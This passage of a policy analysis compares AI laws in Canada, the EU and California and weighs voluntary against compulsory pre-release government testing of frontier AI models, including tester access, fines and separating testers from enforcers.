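| Models covered | "High-impact" systems, to be defined in regulations | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Notice | When use of a system caused or was likely to cause material harm | Within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold | A published report by the time of release |
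| Access | Minister could order an audit | Regulator can demand access to evaluate a model | No government right to test |
| Power to stop | Yes, for a serious risk of imminent harm | Regulator can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation |

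A law can use computing power to decide which models must be tested. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger. If engineers find a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations will need only 5 × 10^25, and it will fall outside California's law without being any safer. Capability would be a better test, but someone would have to evaluate each model to determine whether the law required an evaluation.

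The law also has to define what counts as a new model. Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same name, but the later one finished the British institute's simulated attack twice as often. eWeek raises the related question of whether a test should cover only the base model or the agent a customer would use, with its tools, passwords and network access. A law that covered only base models would be simpler to write, but much of the danger in the summer's incidents came from what the agents were connected to.

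A law requiring developers to give notice a fixed period before launch could leave the institute with too many models to test at once, because developers often release models around the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic released seven named models between 1 and 28 September 2026, two of them versions of the same model. If a law had required 30 days for testing, the institute would have had all seven at the end of August and would have had to choose between them or test them all badly. The EU's deadline depends on a model's training rather than its launch date, so it can also cover a model that a company uses only internally. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on training and internal use among the gaps in the current system.

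If a law doesn't specify what access testers get, a developer could comply by giving them an ordinary customer account, with the filters on and no access to documents or staff. The EU's regulator can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. According to Smith, the British clause would allow both inspection and testing, which could cover documents as well as models. According to Scott's summary, the Paris call promises only "some" independent testing, so a company could choose the easiest kind.

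The British committee rightly listed a "power to stop" and access to models as separate gaps, since a government could have either without the other. It also wanted stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", a problem most obvious with open-weight models. The Ada Lovelace Institute would let a regulator set conditions for release, which is stronger than advice but weaker than a ban. For example, a regulator might allow a launch only after the developer had fixed a particular jailbreak. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta suggested that the cyber bill should consider kill switches, which would stop an agent that was already running and could be useful even if no one had the power to block its release.

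A fixed fine for refusing testing may be too small to deter a large company. A developer with £20 billion in annual revenue that expected to earn an extra £100 million by launching two weeks early would gain £82 million by ignoring the law and paying an £18 million fine. A fine of 3% of revenue would cost it £600 million. Lawmakers also have to decide what to do about a company that refuses because another government has told it to. Punishing it might be unfair, but excusing it would give other governments a way to block British testing.

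### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Narayan argued mainly that the voluntary system had worked, since three leading developers were already providing access. His department had earlier argued that rigid rules would adapt badly to such a fast-changing technology. Baker warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

The better argument is that compulsory testing could make companies less candid. Anthropic told government testers where its safeguards were weak, and OpenAI met the institute about once a week. Although a law can require a company to give a tester an account, it can't easily require an engineer to mention that the classifier behaves strangely when a request is in Welsh. If that remark could later support a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve it first, and the testers might not get a formal answer until after the launch.

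Losing this sort of close work would matter, since it has produced the clearest fixes so far. But a law could set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more. It could also prevent a regulator from punishing a company for a flaw it had volunteered and promptly repaired. Under a legal duty, developers would still have their own reasons to want skilled attackers to find flaws in private.

The rapid pace of change in AI is a good argument against writing the tests into an act of Parliament. In 2026 the institute found that its usual token limits could hide much of what the newest models can do, and a statute that specified the old limits would have been out of date within months. The pace of change is a weaker argument against a basic duty to provide access, because ministers or a regulator could update the details.

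The fear that companies will leave is harder to assess. Britain is a smaller market than the EU or the United States, and ministers want the companies' offices, data centres and research money. A developer might delay a launch in Britain to avoid a test, as technology companies have sometimes done in the EU, but leaving altogether would be more expensive. MPs on the business committee also made an economic argument for compulsory testing, saying that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

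### The case for compulsion

Refusals are the most obvious problem with the voluntary system, and the American request of September 2026 showed how little Britain could do about them. Even when no foreign government is involved, a developer can agree to easy tests and refuse awkward ones.

Voluntary testing also burdens companies unevenly. Narayan listed three companies as providing access, although ten had endorsed government testing at Bletchley Park in 2023. Meta and xAI endorsed it but were not on Narayan's list. Companies that cooperate use staff time on the tests and risk an embarrassing report, while those that stay away avoid both. A general duty would at least remove this disadvantage for companies that cooperate.

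Personal relationships matter more when testing is voluntary. Onwurah complained in her September letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Nothing suggests that Clifford influenced any test, but a company legally required to provide access would have less to negotiate through personal contacts.

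Another complaint is that developers don't have to act on the results. The institute could tell a developer that its model can attack a defended bank, and the developer could still launch it immediately. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed regulator would close this gap. In Canada, Taylor Owen objected on similar grounds to using the threat of regulation as an incentive, because OpenAI was left to judge for itself whether it had kept the promises it made after Tumbler Ridge.

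Even a responsible developer might prefer a law. Two companies might each think another month of testing wise but launch anyway, because each expects to lose customers if it waits alone. Neither would lose customers to the other if a law made both wait. Burnham may have heard this argument from people in the industry who were worried about the lack of guardrails. Such a law works only if it covers the companies' main competitors, including those in China. That is a good reason to pursue an international agreement, though it hardly justifies doing nothing in the meantime.

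Making testing compulsory doesn't improve the tests. If no reliable evidence shows that today's safety techniques will work on much stronger systems, a regulator that approved such a system after a month of testing would still be guessing whether it was safe. Its approval might also give the public more confidence in the model than the tests justified. The power to refuse or delay approval would then be more useful than the power to test.

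### Keeping the testers separate from the enforcers

Much of the argument about candour no longer applies if one body tests models and another punishes developers. British aviation works roughly this way. Air accident investigators find out why a plane crashed without assigning blame, and a separate regulator makes and enforces the rules. Pilots and airlines have more reason to be frank with investigators who cannot take away their licences.

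The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would fit this pattern if the government institute remained the technical expert and the new regulator made the decisions. Holmes's bill would create an AI authority and have accredited outsiders audit companies, though it covers AI businesses in general rather than pre-release tests of frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the government institute help set requirements for private testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service, which already checks laboratories and inspectors, certify the firms that meet them. Having more qualified testers would help in a month like September 2026. However, a firm paid by the developer it tests would have a reason to be lenient, and certification wouldn't give it the right to access a model if the developer refused.

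Separating the institute from the regulator would have little effect if the regulator automatically received everything the testers learned, because developers would then treat the two as one body. A law could instead require the institute to report only refusals of access and findings above an agreed level of severity. Engineers could then discuss ordinary bugs freely with the institute, which would still have to report a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

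Canada could divide the work in the same way, with its institute testing and another body enforcing. The lapsed act would have given most of the enforcement to a minister, helped by a commissioner from the minister's department. Critics objected that this department was also responsible for promoting the industry. The institute is now part of the same department.
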